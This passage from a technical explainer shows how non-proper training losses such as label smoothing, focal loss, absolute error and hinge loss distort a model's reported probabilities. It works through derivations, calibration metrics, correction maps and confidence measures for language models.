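# How Non-Proper Training Losses Distort Model Confidence

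## What makes a training loss proper, and what does that promise about confidence?

Many machine-learning systems attach a probability to their answers, as when a spam filter gives an email a 0.97 probability of being spam. Training adjusts the model to lower a *loss function*, a formula that turns each prediction and its outcome into a penalty. A loss is *proper* if reporting the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. Several widely used training losses are not proper, at least when engineers read the model's output as a probability in the usual way. Even a model that minimises one of these losses perfectly will report probabilities that are too high or too low, and a few lines of calculus are often enough to work out which before training.

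The idea of a proper loss is older than machine learning. Meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts, and one worry was that a forecaster who knew the grading formula would report whatever scored well instead of what he expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for probability forecasts that removes the incentive for this "hedging". The same problem arises in exams that let students spread probabilities over the possible answers. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, worked out which scoring systems let students maximise their expected score if and only if they report their honest degrees of belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the modern definition, which is still stated in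 terms of a forecaster, though in machine learning a model's output takes the place of the forecaster's report.

### One input, seen a hundred times

Take a yes/no question about some input. Write η for the true probability that the answer is yes, and q for the probability the model reports. A loss then consists of two curves: L₁(q), the penalty if the answer turns out to be yes, and L₀(q), the penalty if it turns out to be no. The expected loss at this input, the average penalty over many repetitions, is

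η L₁(q) + (1 − η) L₀(q).

The loss is proper if q = η minimises this expression for every η, and *strictly proper* if q = η is always the only minimiser. It is non-proper if, for some η, another report gives a lower value.

Suppose the same input appears 100 times in the data and the answer is yes on 80 of them, and take η to be 0.8. The most common training loss is *log loss*, also called cross-entropy, which is −ln q if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − q) if it is no. Its average over the 100 cases is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q). The derivative with respect to q is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), and setting it to zero gives 0.8(1 − q) = 0.2q, so q = 0.8.

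*Squared error*, which forecasters call the Brier score, is (1 − q)² for a yes and q² for a no. Brier's own version adds up the squared errors over all the classes, which doubles the figure when there are two. The average is 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², and its derivative, −1.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 2q − 1.6, is also zero at q = 0.8. The average log loss and average squared error both curve upward everywhere, so each has only this one minimum. The same steps with η in place of 0.8 give q = η, so both losses are strictly proper.

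Here are the averages for several possible reports, with absolute error, |y − q|, for contrast (y is 1 for yes and 0 for no).

| Report q | Log loss | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.526 | 0.170 | 0.380 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.320 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.170 | 0.260 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.196 | 0.206 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Even the best report has some expected loss, because no report makes a random outcome predictable. Absolute error, in the last column, keeps falling all the way to q = 1, although it looks as harmless a penalty as squared error. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) uses absolute error as a counterexample because its minimiser is 1 whenever η is above one half and 0 whenever η is below.

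Misclassification loss is 1 when the reported probability q is on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise. When the true probability η is 0.8, every q above 0.5 has an expected loss of exactly 0.2. The loss is proper because reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss, but reporting 0.51 or 0.99 minimises it too. A loss that is proper but not strictly proper therefore guarantees almost nothing about confidence.

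### Distortion, and when it can be undone

The *distortion map* of a loss maps each true probability η to the report q that minimises the expected loss. For a strictly proper loss, it is the identity, so 0.8 maps to 0.8. For absolute error, it is a step function from 0 to 1.

Cubed error, |y − q|³, gives something in between. Setting the derivative of η(1 − q)³ + (1 − η)q³ to zero leads to

q/(1 − q) = √(η/(1 − η)),

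so the odds the model reports are the square root of the true odds. At η = 0.8 the true odds are 4 to 1, the reported odds are 2 to 1, and q is 0.667. An overseer who knows that cubed error produced the number can square the odds and get 0.8 back. This inverse is the *correction map*. It exists only if different true probabilities lead to different reports, which is why nothing can repair a report of 1 from a model that minimises absolute error: the true probability may have been 0.51 or 0.99.

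Most models do not output q directly. A neural network outputs an unrestricted number, the logit, which a fixed formula converts to a probability. A proper loss applied to the converted output is called a *composite loss*. The exponential loss used in boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers, is e^(−F) for a yes and e^F for a no, where F is the raw output. Its minimiser is F = ½ ln(η/(1 − η)). Buja and colleagues show that exponential loss is strictly proper when F is converted to a probability by 1/(1 + e^(−2F)). If the same trained model's F is instead converted by the more familiar 1/(1 + e^(−F)), η = 0.8 comes out as 0.667, the same square-root distortion that cubed error produces. The term "non-proper" therefore always applies to a loss together with the formula that converts outputs to probabilities.

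### Checking reports against outcomes

Nobody can observe η, so we can't compare q with it case by case. We can instead check *calibration*, which means that of the cases the model gives probability q, a share q turn out true. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups, because a single case is either true or false and can't match an intermediate probability, while a set of cases can. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) illustrates this with a single case whose true label is zero and whose error is 0.7.

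A *reliability diagram* plots the share of right answers against confidence, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Brier's paper makes the same comparison in a table of 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 0.2, and only half the time when it was 0.8 or more. The high forecasts were too confident, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

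*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Its confidence in the chosen answer then runs from 0.5 to 1, and three bins of equal width might look like this.

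| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10. The model is *underconfident* in the low bin, where more answers are right than its confidence implies, and *overconfident* in the other two. ECE ignores the direction of these errors. It also depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 answers in one bin, mean confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.73, so the ECE is only 0.08, because the underconfident answers offset some of the overconfident ones. Tracing a distortion back to a training loss requires the whole diagram, because the distortion map predicts the direction of the error.

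Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who gave a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19. A proper loss rewards both calibration and the ability to tell rainy days from dry ones.

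### Picking the right class is a weaker demand

For the earlier input with 80 yeses in 100, models that assign yes a probability of 0.51, 0.8 or 1 all answer yes and are right 80 times. They have the same accuracy, and a loss designed for accuracy may also score them equally.

Researchers call a loss *classification-calibrated* if its minimiser always picks the more probable class, whatever probability it reports. Such a loss may still leave a model badly calibrated in the ordinary sense. The term comes from the theory of surrogate losses, which are smooth or at least convex stand-ins for the misclassification count, which is hard to minimise directly. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, showed how to bound a classifier's excess errors by its excess surrogate loss, which gives a guarantee about its decisions. Absolute error, for instance,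 is classification-calibrated because its minimiser reports 1 when the positive class is more probable and 0 when it is less probable. Hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is also classification-calibrated, but *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) shows that no transformation of the output makes it strictly proper.

### The weight function

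Log loss and squared error are two members of an infinite family, and a single function describes each member. Suppose both penalty curves are differentiable. If the loss is proper, the slope of the expected loss must vanish at q = η, so η L₁′(η) + (1 − η) L₀′(η) = 0 for every η. Rearranged, and written with q as the variable, this becomes

−L₁′(q)/(1 − q) = L₀′(q)/q.

Call the common value w(q), the *weight function*. The two slopes are then −(1 − q)w(q) and q w(q): whoever designs a proper loss may choose w freely, within mild conditions, but once w is fixed neither curve has any freedom left except an added constant. Substituting back gives the slope of the expected loss at any report,

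(q − η) w(q).

With w positive, this derivative is negative below η and positive above it, so the expected loss falls until q reaches η and then rises, which proves the converse. A differentiable loss is therefore proper exactly when its slopes fit this pattern for some w that is never negative, and strictly proper when w is also positive almost everywhere. Buja and colleagues trace the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who derived the condition for questions with two possible answers in a paper on exam scoring.

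For squared error, L₀′(q)/q = 2q/q = 2, a constant. (Buja and colleagues write 1, since multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change its minimiser.) For log loss, L₀′(q) = 1/(1 − q), which gives w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)). Cubed error fails the test because its two ratios, 3(1 − q) and 3q, are equal only at q = 1/2. Among the power losses |y − q|^α, only α = 2 passes.

The weight w sets how heavily the loss penalises errors near each probability. Reporting q when the true probability is a slightly different η adds about ½ w(η)(q − η)² to the expected loss. Under squared error, w is constant, so an error of 0.01 adds the same expected loss at every η. Under log loss, w is 4 at η = 0.5 and about 51 at η = 0.98, so the same small error adds roughly thirteen times as much expected loss at 0.98 as at 0.5.

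We can also understand w through decisions. For example, a doctor might treat a patient whenever the reported probability of disease exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless treatment. Buja and colleagues show that every proper loss is a weighted mixture of the losses from such decisions, with w as the weight on each threshold. Log loss puts enormous weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Misclassification loss puts all its weight on a threshold of one half, so it treats 0.51 and 0.99 the same.

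Leonard Savage gave an equivalent characterisation in 1971, which *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) restates with a self-contained proof. It uses the curve of the lowest achievable expected loss against η, which is η(1 − η) for squared error and the entropy curve for log loss. A loss is proper if and only if this curve is concave and the expected loss from reporting q, as a function of η, is the tangent to the curve at q. A concave curve lies on or below its tangents, so reporting a value other than η can never give a lower expected loss than reporting η. The weight function is the negative of the curve's second derivative.

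### What counts as confidence in a language model

The number q is easy to identify in a classifier with two outputs, but a language model has at least three candidates for it. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 published estimation methods into the corresponding families.

*Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to the pieces of text, or tokens, that make up its answer. Log loss extends to any number of classes K. In the basic training of a language model, each class is a possible next token, and K is the size of the vocabulary. The loss is strictly proper here, but η is the probability that a given token comes next in text of this kind. If a popular misconception fills the training text, a high probability on it can be accurate about the text even though the misconception is false. For answers longer than one token, the analyst must also choose how to combine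 the probabilities. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has probability 0.45 as a whole, but the analyst may instead use the geometric mean, 0.67, so that long answers don't look doubtful merely because they are long.

*Agreement among repeated samples* can be measured without access to the model's internals. The analyst asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the decoding. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the score as the share of samples that match the most frequent answer, so 6 out of 10 gives 0.6, and a model that makes the same mistake all ten times scores 1.0. Exact text matching would understate agreement because the same answer can be worded in several ways, so some methods group the samples by meaning before counting.

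*Stated confidence*, written c, is a probability the model writes out as part of its reply. Next-token training doesn't tie c to whether the answer is true, but a trainer can add a loss that does. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2022 to append a probability to each answer, minimising the squared error between that probability and the model's accuracy on groups of similar questions. This applies a proper loss to c itself. If the model gets 80% of a certain kind of question right, c = 0.8 minimises the loss, by the same calculation as before.

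These numbers can differ for the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and varied only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. After a bare question, the token score averaged 0.149 and was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also requested a probability, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. The chance that a right answer had a higher token score than a wrong one also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757. The same measure for stated confidence was 0.702 throughout, so the choice of context determined which signal looked more informative. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. A claim that a training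 method made a language model overconfident therefore means little unless it specifies which confidence was measured and in what context.

### How far the promise reaches

Everything so far concerns the ideal minimiser, the prediction a perfectly flexible model would make after training on unlimited data. Real models have limited flexibility and limited training data.

With finite data, a proper loss leads the model to the observed frequency, which can differ from the true probability η. If 80 of 100 answers are yes, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.04, and the loss leads the model to 0.8 even if η is really 0.75. Most inputs in a real dataset occur just once, so their observed frequency of yes is either 0 or 1. A model flexible enough to treat every input separately then lowers even a strictly proper loss by reporting certainty, which is one way overfitting makes trained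 networks overconfident.

A model with too little flexibility can also be miscalibrated, even when its training loss is proper. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single feature x. Half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive case is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression, which minimises log loss over smooth S-shaped curves, cannot match these jumps. Its best curve gives about 0.81 on either side of x = 1, where the true probability jumps from 0.5 to 1. A constant prediction of 0.5 belongs to the same family of curves and would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher log loss, so training moves away from it. The weight function also matters under such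 constraints, because two strictly proper losses with the same ideal minimiser can lead to different curves when the model cannot reach it.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its reports carry far less information than the true η for each input. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its reports would lower the expected loss. For example, if 80% of the cases marked 0.9 turn out true, changing every 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the squared error on those cases by 0.01 on average. For squared error, they also prove an approximate version. If smooth adjustments of the reports can lower the expected loss by at most 0.01, then a smoothed relative of ECE is at most 0.1, the square root of that bound. These conditions must hold on new data, but training minimises the loss on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues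 suggest that this is why image classifiers that fitted small datasets exactly were poorly calibrated, while networks trained on so much data that the two losses nearly coincide have often been better calibrated.

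## How do label smoothing and focal loss pull probabilities toward uncertainty?

A flexible network can overfit log loss by making near-certain predictions, so engineers often modify the loss to discourage extreme probabilities. Label smoothing does this directly. Focal loss was developed for a different purpose in object detection, but it also lowers confidence. Both methods change which probabilities minimise the expected loss, so the shift remains however much training data is used. A known formula can reverse the shift in both cases.

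### Label smoothing is log loss on altered labels

An ordinary training label gives probability 1 to the class that occurred and 0 to every other class. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy et al., 2015) proposed mixing this label with a uniform distribution over all K classes. If the uniform distribution has weight ε, the class that occurred gets 1 − ε + ε/K and every other class gets ε/K. The paper used ε = 0.1 for an image classifier with 1,000 classes, which gives targets of 0.9001 and 0.0001.

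Szegedy and colleagues were mainly concerned with the logits. With ordinary labels, the log loss on an example keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises above the others, so no finite logits minimise it. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1. They expected this limit on the gap to reduce overfitting, and they judged the method by its error rate, which fell by about 0.2 percentage points.

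The effect on probabilities takes two lines to derive. Write η_k for the true probability of class k at some input and q_k for the model's report. Over many repetitions of the input, the average smoothed label for class k is (1 − ε)η_k + ε/K, so the expected loss is

−Σ_k [(1 − ε)η_k + ε/K] ln q_k.

This is the expected log loss in a world where class k has probability (1 − ε)η_k + ε/K. Log loss is strictly proper, so the only minimiser is

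q_k = (1 − ε)η_k + ε/K.

With two classes and ε = 0.1, a true probability of η = 0.8 becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.77. An answer that is always right gets 1 − ε + ε/K, which is 0.95 here, and an answer that is always wrong gets ε/K, or 0.05. Label smoothing moves every probability toward 1/K by a fraction ε of its distance from 1/K. The shift is therefore largest where the model should be most certain. It is 0.049 at η = 0.99 but only 0.005 at η = 0.55. The most probable class always has a true probability of at least 1/K, so label smoothing never makes the ideal model overconfident in its chosen answer.

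Szegedy and colleagues also describe the smoothed label as the average result of a random procedure that keeps the true label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws a new one at random. In the previous section's example, an input appears 100 times with 80 yeses. With ε = 0.1, the procedure redraws 8 of the yeses and 2 of the noes on average. Half of the redrawn labels change, so 4 yeses become noes and 1 no becomes a yes, leaving 77 yeses. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) also notes that smoothing and random label flipping give the same expected distribution over labels.

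Label smoothing is an ordinary proper loss on the altered labels, and its minimiser gives their probabilities exactly. It is non-proper only with respect to the original labels. In *Being Properly Improper*, Sypherd, Nock and Sankar describe the general problem that a proper loss on "twisted" data leads a learning algorithm toward the twisted probabilities. If annotators already mislabel some examples at random, log loss alone learns probabilities that are too moderate, and smoothing makes them more moderate still.

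The correction map is a straight line, η = (q − ε/K)/(1 − ε), which turns 0.77 back into 0.8. It keeps the classes in order, so label smoothing is classification-calibrated. The map gives valid probabilities only for outputs between the floor and the ceiling. On a two-class problem with ε = 0.1, a network can still output 0.97, which the formula maps to 1.02. Such an output means that the network has not reached the minimiser on that input.

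*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) splits the label smoothing loss into a weakened form of the usual training signal and a penalty for non-uniform predictions. This split explains why people still use label smoothing to counter overconfidence. For example, *probly* (2026), a software toolkit for uncertainty in machine learning, lists it as a calibration method with ε = 0.1.

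The toolkit also includes label relaxation, a variant that accepts a range of distributions instead of a single softened target. With the toolkit's setting of 0.1, any prediction that gives the observed class at least 0.9 has zero loss. Other predictions incur a penalty equal to their smallest KL divergence from an acceptable distribution. KL divergence is the extra log loss from reporting one distribution when outcomes follow another. When the answer to a yes/no question is uncertain, label relaxation can pull the reported probability q closer to 0.5 than smoothing does. Any q between 0.1 and 0.9 incurs a penalty whichever answer occurs, and setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives q = 0.1 + 0.8η, the same formula as label smoothing with ε = 0.2. At η = 0.8 this is 0.74, compared with 0.77 from smoothing with ε = 0.1. The relaxation helps only when the answer is certain, because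 every report from 0.9 to 1 is then equally good.

### Focal loss and the easy examples

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, wanted to train a detector that examines roughly 100,000 candidate locations in each image. Nearly all of them are background, with perhaps one object for every thousand background locations. The log loss on an easy background location is small, but the sum over so many can swamp the loss from the few objects. Their solution was to multiply log loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the class that occurred. If q is the probability the model gave that class, the focal loss is

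−(1 − q)^γ ln q.

With γ = 0, focal loss equals log loss. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best. With γ = 2, the loss is one hundredth of log loss for an example with q = 0.9, but more than a quarter of it for an example with q below 0.5. Their detector also used a class weight, which the formulas below leave out.

"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" scored its detector by average precision, which depends only on how the candidates rank. A loss can distort every probability without changing this score, as long as it keeps the probabilities in the same order. The detector's success therefore doesn't show whether its probabilities were accurate.

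Multiplying a proper loss by a constant weight leaves its minimiser unchanged, but focal loss uses a weight that depends on the reported probability, and this moves the minimiser. Suppose again that there are 80 yeses and 20 noes, and the model reports q = 0.8. Under log loss, each yes pulls the report up with a slope of 1.25 and each no pulls it down with a slope of 5, so the two groups balance. Under focal loss with γ = 2, each yes pulls up with a slope of only 0.139, while each no pulls down with a slope of 5.78. The total upward pull is 11 and the total downward pull is 116, so the loss falls as q moves down toward one half.

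To find where the two pulls balance, define

φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v ln v.

The upward pull of a yes is φ(q)/q and the downward pull of a no is φ(1 − q)/(1 − q), as differentiating the two penalties shows. At the minimum, therefore,

η φ(q)/q = (1 − η) φ(1 − q)/(1 − q),

or, in terms of odds,

η/(1 − η) = [q/(1 − q)] × [φ(1 − q)/φ(q)].

This equation gives the correction map from q to η explicitly, but the distortion map from η to q has no simple formula and must be solved numerically. For η = 0.8 and γ = 2, the solution is q = 0.627. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) uses the same 80-out-of-100 example and gives about 0.62.

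The table below applies the correction map to several reported probabilities. Each entry is the true probability at which an ideal model would output the reported value.

| Report q | True η if γ = 1 | True η if γ = 2 | True η if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.672 | 0.748 | 0.813 |
| 0.7 | 0.818 | 0.906 | 0.956 |
| 0.8 | 0.922 | 0.976 | 0.994 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.9997 |

Focal loss distorts probabilities substantially even at moderate settings. With γ = 2, a predicted probability of 0.9 corresponds to an error rate of about 3 in 1,000, rather than the 1 in 10 expected from a calibrated model.

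Focal loss has no ceiling like the one in label smoothing, but the ideal report approaches 1 very slowly. Write δ = 1 − q for the reported doubt, and suppose it is small. Since −ln q is then close to δ, the upward pull of a yes is about δ^γ + γδ^γ = (γ + 1)δ^γ. The downward pull of a no is about 1/δ. With η close to 1, the balance becomes (γ + 1)δ^γ ≈ (1 − η)/δ, which gives

1 − q ≈ ((1 − η)/(γ + 1))^(1/(γ+1)).

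For focal loss with γ = 2, the predicted chance of error that minimises the expected loss is roughly the cube root of a third of the true chance of error. If η rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the true chance of error falls by a factor of ten, but the optimal predicted probability rises only from 0.846 to 0.927, so the predicted chance of error falls by about half. The optimal prediction would be 0.99 only if the true chance of error were about 3 in a million.

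### With many classes, focal loss can also make a model overconfident

The calculation extends to K classes with one change. The reports must add up to 1, so at the minimum the pull of each class, η_k φ(q_k)/q_k, must be the same. (If two differed, moving a little probability from one class to the other would lower the loss.) The true probabilities are therefore proportional to q_k/φ(q_k):

η_k = [q_k/φ(q_k)] / Σ_j [q_j/φ(q_j)].

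Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) derived this correction in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*. They proved that q/φ(q) always increases with q, so the class with the highest reported probability is also the most probable class. This makes focal loss classification-calibrated for every γ. They also proved that it is not strictly proper for any γ above zero.

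A report needs no correction if all its nonzero probabilities are equal, because φ is then the same for each of those classes and cancels. This happens when the model is certain of one class, or when it spreads probability evenly over all K classes or over some of them and gives the rest zero. With two classes, the fixed points are 0, one half and 1. Label smoothing leaves only the uniform report unchanged.

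For other reports, the direction of the error depends on the shape of φ. φ(v) equals 1 at v = 0, rises to a peak, then falls back through 1 to reach 0 at v = 1. Dividing the correction formula by q_k gives the ratio of true to reported probability for class k, which is 1/φ(q_k) divided by the average of 1/φ over all classes, weighted by their reported probabilities. The model is overconfident in its top class when 1/φ for that class is below this average, and underconfident when it is above.

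Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive two thresholds from this. For γ = 1, φ(v) = 1 − v − v ln v, which peaks at v = e⁻² (about 0.135) and returns to 1 at v = e⁻¹ (about 0.368). If the top report is at most 0.135, every class with a smaller report also has a smaller φ, so the model is overconfident. If the top report is at least 0.368, every class with a smaller report has a larger φ, so the model is underconfident. For γ = 2, the thresholds are about 0.10 and 0.30.

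Between the thresholds, whether the model is overconfident or underconfident depends on how it spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. For example, suppose γ = 1 and the model gives its top class a probability of 0.25. If it gives five other classes 0.15 each, the true probability of the top class is 0.256 and the model is slightly underconfident. If it spreads the remaining 0.75 evenly over 999 classes, the true probability is 0.234 and the model is overconfident.

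The upper threshold is below 0.5 for every γ. Focal loss therefore makes the ideal model underconfident whenever its highest reported probability is above 0.5 but below 1. With two classes, the highest reported probability can't be below 0.5, so underconfidence is the only possible error. Overconfidence requires a low highest probability and other classes with even lower ones. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found overconfidence numerically with as few as five classes, with γ at most 0.03.

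Komisarenko and Kull contradict part of this with a proposition that, for any number of classes, the correction never lowers the top report, which would rule out overconfidence. One counterexample has 1,000 classes, γ = 1, and a top report of 0.10, with the other classes sharing the rest equally. The correction then gives a true probability of 0.090. Their proof assumes that q/φ(q) curves upward everywhere from 0 to 1, but it curves downward for small q. Their multiclass numerical work used three and four classes, too few to reveal the problem. The error is small in this example, and the two papers' results agree for top reports above one half, which matter most when someone wants to rely on a confident answer.

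### A proper loss behind a fixed layer

The same correction formula can be added to a network trained with focal loss as a final layer, with no adjustable parameters, that outputs the corrected probability. Komisarenko and Kull prove that focal loss, written as a function of this corrected probability, is a proper loss. They call the added layer the *focal calibration map*, and since it usually raises the top probability, they describe focal loss as a confidence-raising transformation followed by a proper loss. This description doesn't change the loss values or gradients, so the network learns the same weights.

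Focal loss is thus a composite loss, like the exponential loss in the previous section. It is non-proper if engineers read the softmax output (the standard conversion of K logits into K probabilities) as the model's confidence, but proper if they read the output of the extra layer instead. In *Calm Composite Losses*, Bao and Charoenphakdee (2025) show that several other losses are also non-proper when the model's outputs are read in the usual way, but become strictly proper with a suitable conversion. They also give a sufficient condition for such a conversion to exist.

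The hidden proper loss has no closed formula, because writing it down requires the inverse of the correction map, but its weight function can still be computed. For γ = 2, the weight at η = 0.5 is 0.89, compared with 4 for log loss. Near certainty, it is about a third of the log-loss weight. Relative to log loss, the hidden loss therefore weights the extremes about one and a half times as heavily as the middle. This is compatible with focal loss's reputation for ignoring easy examples, which concerns the loss at a given softmax output, whereas the weight function describes errors in the corrected probability. Because the weights differ, two networks of limited flexibility, one trained with log loss and the other with focal loss, could still disagree after correction.

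The argument also works for any smooth, convex penalty f(q) that depends only on the report for the class that occurred and falls as that report rises. At an interior minimum, the products η_k f′(q_k) must all be equal, so each true probability η_k is proportional to −1/f′(q_k). For log loss, −1/f′(q) equals q, so no correction is necessary. For cubed error with two classes, the true odds are the square of the reported odds, as before.

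*Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind and uses it to design variants of focal loss. As printed, the theorem requires a strictly negative slope at q = 1, which excludes focal loss itself because its slope there is zero. The earlier proof by Komisarenko and Kull covers that case. One of the variants multiplies log loss by e^(−(1−q)/2). This factor grows with q instead of shrinking, so the rule predicts a shift toward overconfidence, and solving for η = 0.8 gives a report of 0.86.

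### Focal loss is nearly a change of temperature

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised, divides a trained network's logits by a number T fitted on held-out data. A T above 1 moves the probabilities toward uniform and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. For two classes, the focal correction is almost the same operation with T below 1. Komisarenko and Kull prove that at every logit the corrected probability lies between the results of temperature scaling with

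T = 1/(γ + 1) and T = 1/(γ + 1 − ½ ln(γ + 1)).

For γ = 2 the two temperatures are 0.333 and 0.408. (The inequality displayed in their proposition, which the thesis repeats, divides the logit by γ + 1. Temperature scaling with T = 1/(γ + 1) would multiply it, and the proof supports the multiplication.)

They also searched for the single temperature that best matches each γ. The match was very close, with a maximum difference below 0.001 in probability, and the best temperatures roughly followed the line

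1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85.

At γ = 2 the line gives a multiplier of 2.75. Multiplying the logit of the 0.627 output by 2.75 gives a probability of 0.806, while multiplying by 2.68 gives 0.800, so the line is a good rule of thumb but slightly less accurate than the best temperature at this γ. Focal loss with γ = 2 therefore leads an ideal two-class model to output logits about 2.7 times smaller than the true log odds. Someone who saw only those outputs could easily conclude that an engineer had trained the model with log loss and then applied a temperature of 2.7.

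The resemblance weakens with more classes. The best-fitting line is 1/T ≈ 0.64γ + 0.91 for three classes and 1/T ≈ 0.47γ + 0.85 for four. The largest error grows to about 8 percentage points at high γ, and Komisarenko and Kull conclude that a single temperature can't reliably replace the correction.

Temperature scaling and the exact focal correction treat unlikely classes differently. Suppose a model trained with focal loss at γ = 2 gives two of its many classes probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. Temperature scaling raises the ratio of any two probabilities to the power 1/T, so with 1/T = 2.75 the ratio of 10 becomes 562. The focal correction multiplies the ratio by φ(0.001)/φ(0.01), which only lowers it to about 9.4. This is because focal loss strongly compresses the gap between a likely class and the rest but hardly changes the proportions among unlikely ones. In a synthetic three-class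 problem with known probabilities, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that temperature scaling left a clear error after focal training, while the exact correction removed nearly all of it.

### Thresholds need the same translation as probabilities

A model trained with either loss can support good decisions if its user compares the converted probability with the decision threshold. Classification-calibration covers only the choice of the most probable class, but the doctor in the previous section might set the threshold for treatment at 0.9. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, show that for a two-class composite loss with a smooth, invertible conversion, the converted probability leads to the right decision at every threshold exactly when the underlying proper loss is strictly proper. Comparing the raw report with the same threshold can lead to a very different decision.

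With γ = 2, an ideal focal model reports 0.694 when the true probability is 0.9. A doctor who applied the 0.9 threshold to the raw output would fail to treat patients whose true probability was between 0.9 and 0.997. Under label smoothing with ε = 0.1 and two classes, the correct cut-off for the raw output is 0.86. If the doctor instead required a true probability of 0.96 and applied that threshold to the raw output, an ideal smoothed model would never reach it, even for a patient who certainly had the disease.

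Correcting the reported probability or converting the decision threshold gives the same decision, but both require the user to know the loss and its setting. A reported probability of 0.7 corresponds to a true probability of 0.722 under this label smoothing, 0.818 under focal loss with γ = 1 and 0.956 with γ = 3. Both methods also require a network close to the ideal minimiser. If overfitting has already raised the network's reported probabilities, the focal correction raises them further, and it made calibration worse in some of the experiments by Charoenphakdee and colleagues.

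## Why do hinge-style and linear losses push answers to extremes?

Hinge loss, which trains support vector machines, and linear losses such as absolute error have the same ideal output for an answer that is barely more likely than not as for one that is almost certain. No formula can undo this distortion, as one can for label smoothing and focal loss. A family of power losses lies between log loss and the linear losses, and exaggerates confidence by an amount that depends on one setting. Researchers have recently used some of these losses to fine-tune language models.

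### Hinge loss keeps only the side of one half

A support vector machine outputs a score F, and the sign of F is its answer. Hinge loss is max(0, 1 − F) if the true answer is yes and max(0, 1 + F) if it is no. For scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss is

η(1 − F) + (1 − η)(1 + F) = 1 − (2η − 1)F,

which is a straight line in F. If η is above one half, the line slopes down, so the loss falls until F = 1. Beyond that point the yeses have no loss left to save while the noes keep getting more expensive, so the loss rises again. The ideal score is therefore 1 for every η between 0.5 and 1, and −1 for every η between 0 and 0.5. With 80 yeses in 100, the expected loss falls from 1 at F = 0 to 0.4 at F = 1. With 51 yeses it falls only to 0.98, but the minimum is in the same place.

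A score of 1 could thus mean a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, and no correction map can tell them apart. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* gives the general condition that a conversion can make a loss strictly proper only if no converted score is ideal for two different values of η. In *Comment*, a response to an article on support vector machines, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) point out that under reasonable conditions a trained machine's score converges to the ideal one as the data grow, so in the limit it shows only which side of one half the probability is on.

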